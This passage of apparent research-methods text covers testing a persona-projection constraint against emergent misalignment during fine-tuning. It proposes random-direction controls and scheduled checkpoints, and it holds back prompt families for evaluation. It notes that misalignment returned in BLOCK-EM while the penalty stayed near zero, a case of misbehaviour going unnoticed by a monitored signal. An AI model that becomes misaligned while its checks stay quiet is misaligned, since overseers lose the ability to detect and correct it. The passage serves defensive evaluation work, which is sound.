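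The random control should remove as much of the model's normal activity as the persona projection does, so a few purely random directions are not enough. The developer can draw random combinations of directions that the model uses heavily and choose a set that contains the same share of the activations' squared length as the persona directions. If this control prevents recklessness as well as the persona projection does, the persona estimate added nothing. If it also damages the investment task as much, the protection may come from restricting what the model can learn.

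The longer run matters because, in BLOCK-EM, misalignment returned while the penalty stayed near zero. For a planned run of one epoch, the developer could test after a quarter, a half, one, two and four epochs, using both plain and newsletter-style prompts at each point. The developer could also use the monitor by Nghiem and colleagues to choose additional checkpoints, but should run the scheduled tests even if it raises no alarm.

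If a constraint fails on a family of prompts, adding those prompts to the reference set may fix the failure. Those prompts then can't independently test the repaired constraint, and new prompts from the same family can't test how well it works on unfamiliar kinds of input. The developer should hold back some families until the method, training length and constraint strength are final.
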